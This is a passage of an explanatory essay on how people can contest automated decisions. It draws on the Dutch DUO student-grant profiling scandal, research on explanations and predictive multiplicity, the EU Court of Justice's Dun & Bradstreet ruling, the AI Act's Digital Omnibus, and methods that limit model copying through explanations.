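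Most auditors cannot get data on origin, partly because privacy law restricts its collection. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without it. The tool starts with all students in one group and marks each as high risk or not. It repeatedly splits the group in which these ratings vary most, putting students with similar education, age and distance together in each of the two new groups. It keeps a split only if both new groups are large enough and at least one has as high a share of high-risk students as the group it came from. The researchers used 80% of the data to form the groups and the other 20% to test the differences between them. Testing on the same data would have exaggerated the differences, since the tool looks for groups that differ.

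For 2014, the tool found three groups among the 214,599 students whose distance was known. The researchers then used the aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

| Typical students in the group | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
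| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational, close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students with a non-European background are much more likely to be in the third group, so even if origin made no difference to ratings within a group, about 28% of them would be rated high risk, compared with 18% of other students. The actual gap is wider, partly because each of these large groups contains students with very different scores.

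The tool did little more than rediscover the profile's scoring table, because it grouped students by the three characteristics the profile uses and measured bias by the profile's own rating. The connection with origin came from the national statistics, not from the tool. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and accept that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

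### The bias that staff added

Staff widened the gap by choosing students with a non-European background for home visits about six times as often as students of Dutch origin. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, an article in the Rotterdam university magazine Erasmus Magazine, reports that even among students with a low risk score, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be selected, so the profile alone probably doesn't explain the sixfold difference.

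The instructions to staff may explain part of the disparity. One seemingly harmless instruction was to skip student houses. Residents of these houses often choose their new housemates, and PwC cites research that this can lead to discrimination and that students without a migration background are overrepresented there. A student who rented a room from an aunt got no such exemption. The ministry reports no sign that individual officials discriminated deliberately. However, staff had some freedom in what information to collect, and PwC could not reproduce how they had made their selections.

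The audits differ on the later steps. PwC found that students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were not disproportionately likely to lose the grant after a visit, but the data on individual origins suggest that the bias extended to the home visits.

### What DUO and the ministry could have noticed

PwC's search of the files contradicts Holstege and colleagues' claim that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. In February 2010, while the profile was still in development, the people working on it knew that it mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover document from early June noted that misuse seemed to be more common among minorities, such as students of Moroccan descent, but the remark was gone from the next version later that month. In 2013, DUO's own team recorded "a certain bias" in the reports of external inspectors.

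In 2022, after a scandal about racism at the tax authority, the education minister asked DUO about its selection methods. DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria based on nationality, but that it was hard to assess its own methods and an outside party should investigate. PwC found no evidence that such an investigation took place. When journalists broke the story in June 2023, DUO first responded that the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, a response the minister passed on in Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2023). This was true of the rules, but it did not address a complaint about their effect.

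The results of the checks also gave false reassurance. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2012) reports that 41% of the high-risk students checked in 2011 actually lived with a parent, up from 28% the year before, and attributes the rise partly to improvements in the profile. But inspectors had visited only students whom DUO already suspected. To find out whether the profile worked, DUO also needed to know how often other students cheated.

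Random samples from 2014 and 2017 eventually made that comparison possible. Age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Predictive value matters legally because European law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the ministry concluded that age and education were neither suitable nor necessary for achieving it.

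### Students in court

Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that the journalists uncovered the pattern by approaching 70 lawyers, 32 of whom provided information on 376 court cases. In 367 of those cases (98%), the student had a migration background. DUO lost about one case in four.

These figures were a strong warning, but they could not show how often DUO had checked each group. The lawyers who replied may not have been typical, and students who go to court may differ from those who pay. In the later population data, 86% of students who lodged an objection with DUO had a non-European background, which is consistent with the earlier figures.

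Students who went to court usually argued about where they lived. From 2012, DUO no longer had to prove that a student lived with a parent, only that the student did not live at the registered address. It sometimes relied on neighbours saying they had never seen the student, which is hard to refute. A student who won kept the grant, but the profile stayed the same, because DUO had used it only to choose whom to visit, not as the legal reason for its decision.

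After some court rulings, DUO's inspectors had to tell students earlier that they did not have to answer questions, and only authorised inspectors could make visits. But a manual search of eleven years of objections and appeals found only two that raised profiling or the way DUO selected students. DUO had not digitised the files, which made it harder to see patterns across them.

The profile finally determined the outcome of a case on 29 October 2024. A court in the province of Overijssel held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had led inspectors to visit the student's home. DUO had no other evidence to support its decision, so the court annulled it. The student could make this argument only after the audits had established the discrimination.

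### What publishing the scoring table would have changed

The profile was partly public. In its 2012 letter, the ministry named age, type of education and unlikely combinations of addresses as criteria, but not the points or factors. One party in parliament had already raised the right questions without needing the scoring table. In Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2009), a record of questions from members of parliament, it asked whether research supported the assumption that misuse was more likely close to the parents' home, and whether what the ministry had learned about the target group included ethnic background.

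Publishing the full table would still have helped. Students could have calculated their own scores and checked whether DUO had the right address for their parents. They would also have seen that a student at the lowest vocational levels scored 50% more than a university student of the same age living equally far from home. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) condemns the profile as discrimination based on socio-economic status as well as race. The socio-economic charge is fairly easy to support from the table, which scores types of education differently.

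The table would not have revealed the racial disparity. An 18-year-old with a score of 120 could have suspected that living near one's parents was more common in some communities, but could not have shown that the profile flagged one group twice as often as another. The student also could not have learned from the table whether age predicted misuse, or what staff did with the list afterwards. Secrecy made the profile harder to question, but proving the profile's effect required data about hundreds of thousands of other people.

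### Apology, repayment and the next profile

The minister stopped use of the profile in June 2023 and switched to random checks. On 1 March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination. The technology magazine Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found the algorithm's use discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria.

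In November 2024, the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the profile, for about 10,000 students. The ministry accepted that these included some students who had cheated, because the same flaw affected the evidence in every case and it could no longer collect new evidence. It expected to spend €47 million on the repayments and another €14 million on carrying them out. DUO made the first corrections in September 2025.

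Compensation comes on top of that. In *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, April 2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm its decisions had caused. Students who had a home visit but no penalty are to be offered €500, and those who also had a penalty €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment if they prefer. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

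In 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop such profiling altogether and instead check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. The commission said that an agency that still wants to use a profile should first show that it is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects.

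The ministry objected in 2024 that random visits find less fraud than a good profile and disturb more honest students. DUO's figures partly support this. About 31% of the students selected for further investigation had misused the grant. The ministry estimated in 2012 that there were 20,000 to 25,000 offenders, which is roughly one in ten of the students who received the grant in 2014. But that estimate was based on checks of students under suspicion, and DUO's profile was not a good one. DUO is now developing a new system to detect misuse, and the minister has promised an independent review before it comes into use.

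## What evidence overturns a decision, and do the rules supply it?

The student in the Dutch court case decided in 2024 won by showing how DUO had chosen whom to visit, which the scoring table alone could not have revealed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask more generally what evidence should make a decision-maker reverse an automated decision. They judge each decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay and accepts a certain level of risk, so a rejected applicant can argue that the refusal did not meet those standards. They leave aside objections to the standards themselves and ethical objections such as discrimination.

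### How a refusal can be wrong

Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. The framework compares three decisions about an applicant:

- The decision that fits the true outcome is to approve if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The decision that the facts warrant is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true facts on the features the model uses, p(x) is the probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ is the threshold, 0.8.
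- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file records.

The loan list gives no probabilities, so its actual decision is simply the outcome of the rule that fires.

A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it is wrong about the true outcome and "epistemically contestable" if the facts don't warrant it. A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. If 60% of people with Dana's facts repay, the facts warrant a refusal, but the refusal is still wrong about Dana if Dana would repay.

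Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about someone with similar facts, and the model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it merely estimates such a person's probability wrongly. Neither finding obliges the lender to reverse its decision to refuse Dana, because most models make errors somewhere.

### Errors that belong to someone else

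People often hope to contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Applications this similar should presumably get the same decision, so the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal stands.

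This limit provably applies to three common kinds of explanation, even when the common-sense belief is correct. The counterexamples use a model with one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment is x and the threshold is 0.5, so only people above 0.5 should get a loan. The model's estimate rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

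The model refuses one applicant at 0.2 and approves another at 0.26, so the first applicant could learn from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. But both applicants should be refused, so the first has only found evidence that the second was wrongly approved.

For someone with x = 0.6, LIME would show a higher x counting against approval, which is backwards. The model's probabilities around that point are wrong, but everyone there still gets the right decision.

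The Anchors method could produce the rule "if x is between 0.25 and 0.75, approve", even though x below 0.5 is a sufficient reason to refuse. This conflict shows that approval at 0.49 is wrong, but a person approved at 0.55 still deserves the approval.

### Does an exact rule do better?

LIME and Anchors usually only approximate a model, so a defender of readable rules might blame the approximation. But exactness helps only a little. This conclusion is analysis based on the proofs of Freiesleben and colleagues, not one of their results, because they do not examine rule-based classifiers separately.

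The explanations in the counterexamples are exact. The LIME account matches the model perfectly near the person at 0.6, and the anchor has no exceptions. One of the anchors in the credit example is a path copied from a decision tree. The loan list has the same limit. We know from R1 that the lender treats applicants with a missed payment differently at incomes of 29,900 and 30,100, but not which of them the lender has misjudged.

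Exact rules strengthen the argument about direction. LIME's result holds only if the explanation is close enough to the model, and it shows only that some probability is wrong. A reader of exact rules can find a reversal in the decisions themselves, such as the refusal of a German loan and the approval of a larger one. If asking for more money never makes repayment more likely, at least one of those two decisions is wrong, but the reversal doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

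An argument from a sufficient reason can show that the decision itself is wrong, provided that the reason covers the applicant. If an income above 60,000 warrants approval whatever the other recorded facts are, and R3 refuses someone who earns 70,000, that refusal is wrong. The same argument doesn't apply to Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, because the person at 0.55 does not meet the condition "below 0.5". But the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about income, and the applicant could make it against a black box too. The only advantage of having the text of R3 is that the lender cannot reply that it had already weighed the applicant's income under that rule.

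### Wrong facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data was incorrect. If a loan applicant proves that the file is wrong, and the model decides differently on the true facts, then the refusal was unwarranted, assuming the model is right about what any given set of facts warrants. The lender could reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model.

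They recommend that lenders show applicants their recorded data and let them test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. A published rule list does not show applicants their recorded data, but it makes the testing unnecessary because Dana can apply the rules to any facts. It also shows which corrections matter, which Omar needed to know because correcting his payment record alone did not get him a loan.

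Huang and Grote give an example in which the applicant's file matters most. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, old data or a faulty formula. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error if it gave the ratio below which she would have been approved and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply check its record with her.

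If the bank refused Aisha under a rule about her ratio, that rule would always include the ratio, so it is more dependable than a counterfactual that the bank picks. But the rule "if the ratio is above 40%, refuse" doesn't include the figure on file or the formula used to calculate it.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote find counterfactuals more useful for exposing discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose results on a personality test counted against him. He needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. Even then, he would have had to show that his condition caused the result and had little bearing on the job. The employer could have withheld that counterfactual and told him, just as truthfully, that a PhD would have got him the job.

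Giving everyone the right counterfactuals requires checking many combinations of features. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer should not use, there are 1,023 combinations of features to change.

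Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test them on the model a limited number of times, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker with legal and specialist knowledge would help people decide what to test, since they may not realise which of their circumstances matter. Huang and Grote accept that this costs money, and that well-placed people could use what they learn to game the model.

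If the lender publishes its list, Dana doesn't need a quota of questions to reconstruct the model. Anyone can also check whether race or sex is a condition, alone or in combination. But a rule can disadvantage a group without using either, as the DUO profile shows. Dana might still need a case worker to point out that the takeover is relevant.

Huang and Grote seem to value counterfactuals more than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they set a lower standard. They consider information sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that justifies reversing the decision. The two papers also cover different wrongs. If changing only the applicant's race would have reversed a loan refusal, the applicant has a strong moral complaint even if the lender's prediction was right.

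### Evidence the rules never used

A refusal can follow from correct facts and a sound model and still be unwarranted once someone adds a further fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. For example, a student whom a school accuses of cheating might produce drafts and a version history that the detection software never considered. In their notation, with X for the model's features and E for the new evidence, the evidence overrules the decision if

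d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

The left side is what the original facts warrant, and the right side is what all the facts warrant together.

Readable rules are especially helpful here because they show which facts weren't considered in a decision. The loan list uses four facts, so Dana can be certain that twelve years of punctual rent payments played no part in the refusal. A black box may have hundreds of inputs, and a short explanation of its decision wouldn't tell Dana whether rent was considered. If the rules were learned, though, Dana can't tell from the finished list whether the algorithm had no data on rent or had it and left it out because it didn't improve the predictions.

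Knowing which pattern to dispute also helps a person challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. From a rule such as "if vegan, predict high risk", he would know exactly what to dispute, but he would need medical knowledge to see that his diagnosis is evidence against the prediction.

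The rules do not show how much new evidence should count. The lender has no model that includes rent, so it can't just rerun Dana's application. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the roles then reverse, so Dana has to explain why the rent payments make repayment sufficiently more likely, and the two sides negotiate.

They justify considering such evidence with a theorem that an ideal model makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it has more features. As stated, this holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail at others. Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 94 of 100 applicants with the same facts will repay. It approves them all and is wrong about six. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 50. Everyone in the first group will repay, as will 44 people in the second. The second group's repayment rate is 88%, so the lender refuses all 50 and is now wrong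 about the 44 who would have repaid.

More evidence still leaves the lender better off, even though it does not always reduce mistaken refusals. A threshold of 90% makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer, and by that measure the cost of the lender's errors falls from 54 to 44.

### Equally good rules that disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Reading a single rule set cannot reveal it. R3 looks equally definite whether every comparable list would refuse Dana or half of them would approve.

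Such disagreement is common because many different rules fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose one list misclassifies 200 of 1,000 past loans and another list of the same length misclassifies 204, so the lender chooses the first. If ten loans were removed, all of which the first list got right and seven of which the second got wrong, the first would still make 200 errors but the second would make 197, and the lender would choose the second. A change to an early rule in a tree or list can also change the later rules, because they depend on it.

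*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method for finding every near-optimal sparse decision tree. A "Rashomon set" is a collection of models that are almost equally good. TreeFARMS scores a tree much as CORELS scores a list, but with a penalty for each leaf instead of each rule. It first finds the best (lowest) score, then sets a cutoff slightly above it and keeps every tree that scores below the cutoff.

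With 20 yes-or-no features and up to four questions on a path, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, far too many to check individually. TreeFARMS therefore discards unpromising beginnings, as CORELS does, but compares them with the cutoff instead of the best score. If the best score is 0.35 and the tolerance is 10%, the cutoff is 0.385, and TreeFARMS drops a partial tree only when every way of completing it would score above that. It also groups subtrees with equal scores to avoid storing the same parts repeatedly.

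On a small benchmark called Monk2, a method that enumerates near-optimal decision trees found about 100 million in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees found 488. On the COMPAS records, enumeration with a tolerance of 15% and a small penalty for leaves produced a trillion trees. Removing 1% of a dataset about restaurant coupons could change which tree was best, although most good trees remained good.

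Newer methods find near-optimal trees much faster. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report finding a set of COMPAS trees in 0.09 seconds, compared with 65 seconds for TreeFARMS. Their method is approximate, but on every dataset where they could check, it found at least 98% of the near-optimal trees on average. For rule lists, *VAR* (2025) describes only incomplete samples. Heile and colleagues prove that a modified version of their method would find all the near-optimal rule lists with one condition per rule.

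In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used TreeFARMS to find over two million near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data. For about 52% of the people in the test data, the trees did not all give the same prediction. That figure counts a person even if only one tree differs, so the researchers also propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models that give the less common prediction, from 0 to 0.5.

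A lender can estimate this ratio with a few hundred models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 trees with varied settings and resampled data, and the trees' predictions differed for 48% of the people. Varying the data was essential. In a test with artificial data, 10,000 trees trained on the same sample missed much of the disagreement, while 200 trees trained on resampled data revealed most of it.

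Counting trees can mislead, because the same policy can often be drawn as many different trees. A policy that can be drawn in 50 ways is counted 50 times. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, examined about 12,785 near-optimal COMPAS trees and found only about 2,135 that differed in their decisions.

Equally good models can also produce the same decision for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. One list might refuse Dana for being new in the job and another for not owning a home. If Dana got R3 removed, the lender could switch to the other list without losing accuracy, and Dana would have to contest the refusal again on different grounds.

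### Thirty models out of a hundred

Suppose the lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant whom its chosen model refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of error in such a case. Either the facts warrant approval, and the 70 models that refuse are wrong, or they warrant refusal, and the 30 that approve are wrong. At least 30 models are therefore wrong about this applicant, whichever it is. If the lender picked its model at random, the estimated chance that its decision is unwarranted is at least

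min(30/100, 70/100) = 30%

This figure describes the lender's choice of a model before the model's decision is known. It is not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If the facts warrant refusal, all 70 models that refuse the applicant are correct. The other 30 show that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, but not that the refusal was wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded facts are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its model to the others. The 100 models must be a random sample of those the lender's procedure could have produced. Even then, 30% is an estimate, and another sample of 100 could easily give 25% or 35%.

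A lender can reject these assumptions in several ways. If it used CORELS, it can reply that it didn't pick a list at random, because the algorithm proved that this list had the best score. The applicant could answer that the proof holds only for the chosen penalty and candidate conditions, and that other sensible choices would have produced other lists. The lender might also have had legitimate reasons to prefer this list, such as that it was shorter or that specialists found it more plausible.

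It could also object to the sample, because a tree whose score is 15% worse than the best is hardly its equal. TreeFARMS gives every tree below the cutoff the same weight, and Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that this includes trees that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. The share of TreeFARMS trees that approve an applicant is therefore not the probability in the theorem. Applicants also can't simply search for a favourable model, since many people could find one among a trillion trees. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random, without regard to the applicant's facts.

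Finally, the lender may say that every threshold has borderline cases and that the applicant is one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research that found that models disagree most near the decision boundary, but also that the disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend involving a person in decisions with a high conflict ratio. Thirty dissenting models out of 100 would be a good reason for such a review, and would probably meet Huang and Grote's lower standard. To get the refusal reversed, the applicant would still need a reason to think that the 30 are right.

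## Does the law treat disclosing the rules as explaining the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The regulation uses the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant express a point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

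Under Article 15, applicants can get the information for doing so, namely a copy of the personal data on file and "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dana might take that phrase to mean the loan list itself, while the lender might think a sentence about responsible lending is enough. The main judgment on the question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025.

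### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her as not creditworthy. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court had already interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring in 2023, so an agency that only supplies a score can be required to give the explanation.

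The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the judges found too little for her to understand the result. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, although the agency had told her nothing more, so she sued again. The Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

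- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. This comes close to giving CK a rule-based model together with her own file, since the intervals serve the same purpose as the income threshold of 30,000 in the loan list.

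The agency's information suggested that CK's credit was very good, yet she had lost the contract because of the actual assessment. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want information she could check. It asked the Court of Justice how detailed "meaningful information" must be, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

### What counts as an explanation

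The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still give the explanation even if its model is complicated.

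Disclosing a model is therefore not the same as explaining its decision. Printing the lender's four rules beside the facts in Dana's file would probably be enough, because the rules are short and plain enough for Dana to understand. A model's actual rules are not always that easy to understand. The credit card model also consists of if-then rules, but it has 7,085 of them, and sending them all to an applicant would almost certainly not be enough. A 19-condition path through a tree might not be enough either, because it is a detailed description of every step. Quoting R3 alone would disclose too little, because it omits Dana's lack of a home, and the Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used.

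The lender may not have to send the list. The Court cites official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm. It suggests that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could then give Dana the two contrastive explanations by writing that it would have approved the loan if Dana had owned a home or had been in the job for a year.

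The same approach could mislead Omar, who needed two facts to change. If the lender varied one fact at a time, it could truthfully report that no single change would have helped, and Omar would not learn that changing certain pairs of facts would have. The Court does not specify which variations a company must try, so a company could still offer the selective counterfactuals that Huang and Grote criticise.

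The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" is easier to meet with a readable model. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its assessment of CK and what it had told her. A lender that uses a rule list can explain a refusal by citing the rules that produced it, whereas one that uses a tool like LIME to explain a black box risks describing principles it never applied.

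The Court treats checking the facts as a separate matter, covered by the right to see one's personal data. Dana would use this right to find a wrong start date.

The judgment does not require the lender to show that R3 is a good rule. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who gave advice on a French system that flags welfare recipients for fraud checks. The experts distinguished descriptive explanations from normative ones, and individual challenges from collective ones. They stressed that explaining and contesting decisions achieve little if the policy behind the system is flawed. Schmude and colleagues also find that EU laws give no guidance on how to turn the rights to explanation and contestation into concrete requirements for a system.

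Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR, read more broadly, arguably already entitles people to the kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. The right to express a point of view would let Dana submit the rent record, and the right to an explanation could include testing the model on other inputs and learning whether equally good models give different results. They concede that this would be costly and could expose proprietary information, but reply that the right to contest may otherwise be meaningless, and that a company unable to support it perhaps should not automate the decision. The judgment partly supports the point about other inputs. It does not mention comparing models, and a lender could reasonably say that models it never used are not part of the procedure it "actually applied".

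### When the lender calls its rules a trade secret

The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet could not decide for itself that secrecy outweighed a person's right of access. A company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

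Dana's lender could therefore keep its list from Dana, at least at first, but not from the authority. Officials could run Omar's file through the list and notice that R3 would refuse him even without the missed payment. But they would not know that another company had taken over Dana's employer unless Dana thought to tell them.

This protection is also slow, and few people would pursue it for years over a €10 phone contract like CK's. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the Court's judgment in February 2025, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

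### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. The right would help Dana if a loan officer refused the loan after seeing the list's output, unless the list is outside the Act because a committee wrote the rules.

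It is uncertain whether lenders already have to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for AI used in credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026.

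Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so it may already apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. For now, Dana would be safer relying on the GDPR.

The amendment may also help people uncover discrimination that the text of the rules does not show. It lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system. DUO had no such data while it used its undisclosed profile, but the amendment might not apply to a case like this, because a scoring table written by officials might not count as an AI system.

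A separate Omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities want those changes clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. They also warn that a request for one's data should not automatically count as abuse when the person has a purpose other than data protection. This matters to Dana, who wants the file in order to get a loan. Uber drivers have similarly used such requests to defend their rights as workers.

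In March, the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the Parliament come next. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. As of December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply as the Court interpreted them.

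### Specific reasons in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, whether a loan officer, a rule list or a neural network made the decision. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, who said in 2022, as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that a company's use of a complex algorithm it doesn't understand does not diminish the applicant's right to those reasons. The Act itself imposes this duty, so it does not depend on the Bureau's statements, though how strictly the Bureau enforces it can change.

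The lender could presumably tell Dana that the reasons were a short time in the job and not owning a home. These reasons are specific, and Dana could check both. But Dana would not necessarily learn that the threshold for time in the job is one year, or what the other rules are.

### A readable model that only its owner reads

Companies often have commercial reasons to hide even a simple model. A competitor can copy a model by submitting many invented applications and training a new model on the answers. Explanations make this faster, because each one can reveal the outcome for a whole group. If a lender explains that it refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the competitor doesn't need to test any more incomes in that range and can next try 5,001.

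Short models are the hardest to protect. The lender's policy, written as a decision set, has only two rules for refusal, so two refusal letters that quoted them would reveal the entire policy. Zhong and colleagues worry that companies will respond by keeping black boxes and explaining them unfaithfully. Their alternative, Faithful Defense, is a method for choosing which true facts to add to a rule so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. It looks for the additions that

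minimise supp(base + extra), subject to |extra| ≤ l

The set of conditions in the rule is base, the set of added facts is extra, supp counts the people in the training data who meet all the conditions, and l limits the number of added facts. As an invented example, suppose 500 past applicants had no home and a short time in the job. If 200 of them were under 25, 150 wanted a car loan, and 40 fitted both descriptions, the lender could add Dana's age and the purpose of the loan. A competitor who saw the letter would then learn about a group of 40 past applicants instead of 500. When a new applicant fits an explanation the lender has already given, the method reuses it.

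Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with simulated attackers who could ask 2,000 questions and explanations that included up to three added facts. The explanations revealed less than the plain rules, and less than rules with randomly chosen additions. On two datasets, the attackers' copies of the model were usually less accurate than copies made using the plain rules, even after all 2,000 questions, but the advantage was less clear on the third. In some tests, the explanations revealed hardly more than giving no explanation. They also always matched the model's decision for anyone else who fitted them, whereas LIME's explanations, used as rules on one dataset, predicted a refusal for about 20% of the people the model approved.

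For someone contesting a decision, though, the added facts are redundant conditions, and Dana could waste time arguing about age or the purpose of the loan. Zhong and colleagues would have the lender warn applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal. Omar would learn from this warning that another rule may apply, but Dana would not learn that two of the four stated conditions are irrelevant.

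The method also seems hard to reconcile with European law. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the duty as enabling people to understand which of their data a company used and how. A letter that lists Dana's age suggests the lender used it. The what-if information the Court recommends creates the reverse problem for the lender, because telling Dana that one year in the job would have been enough reveals the exact threshold.

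### Secrecy, gaming and the other rules

A lender may fear that applicants will game a published list, as well as that competitors will copy it. The risk of gaming depends on the condition. Someone who waits until they have been in a job for a year has met R3 honestly, and the lender loses nothing if time in the job really makes repayment more likely. An applicant who invents a start date commits fraud, which the lender can catch by asking the employer. Secrecy is easier to defend for a profile used to detect fraud. If DUO had published its scoring table, a student living with their parents could have registered at a friend's address far away to get a lower score.

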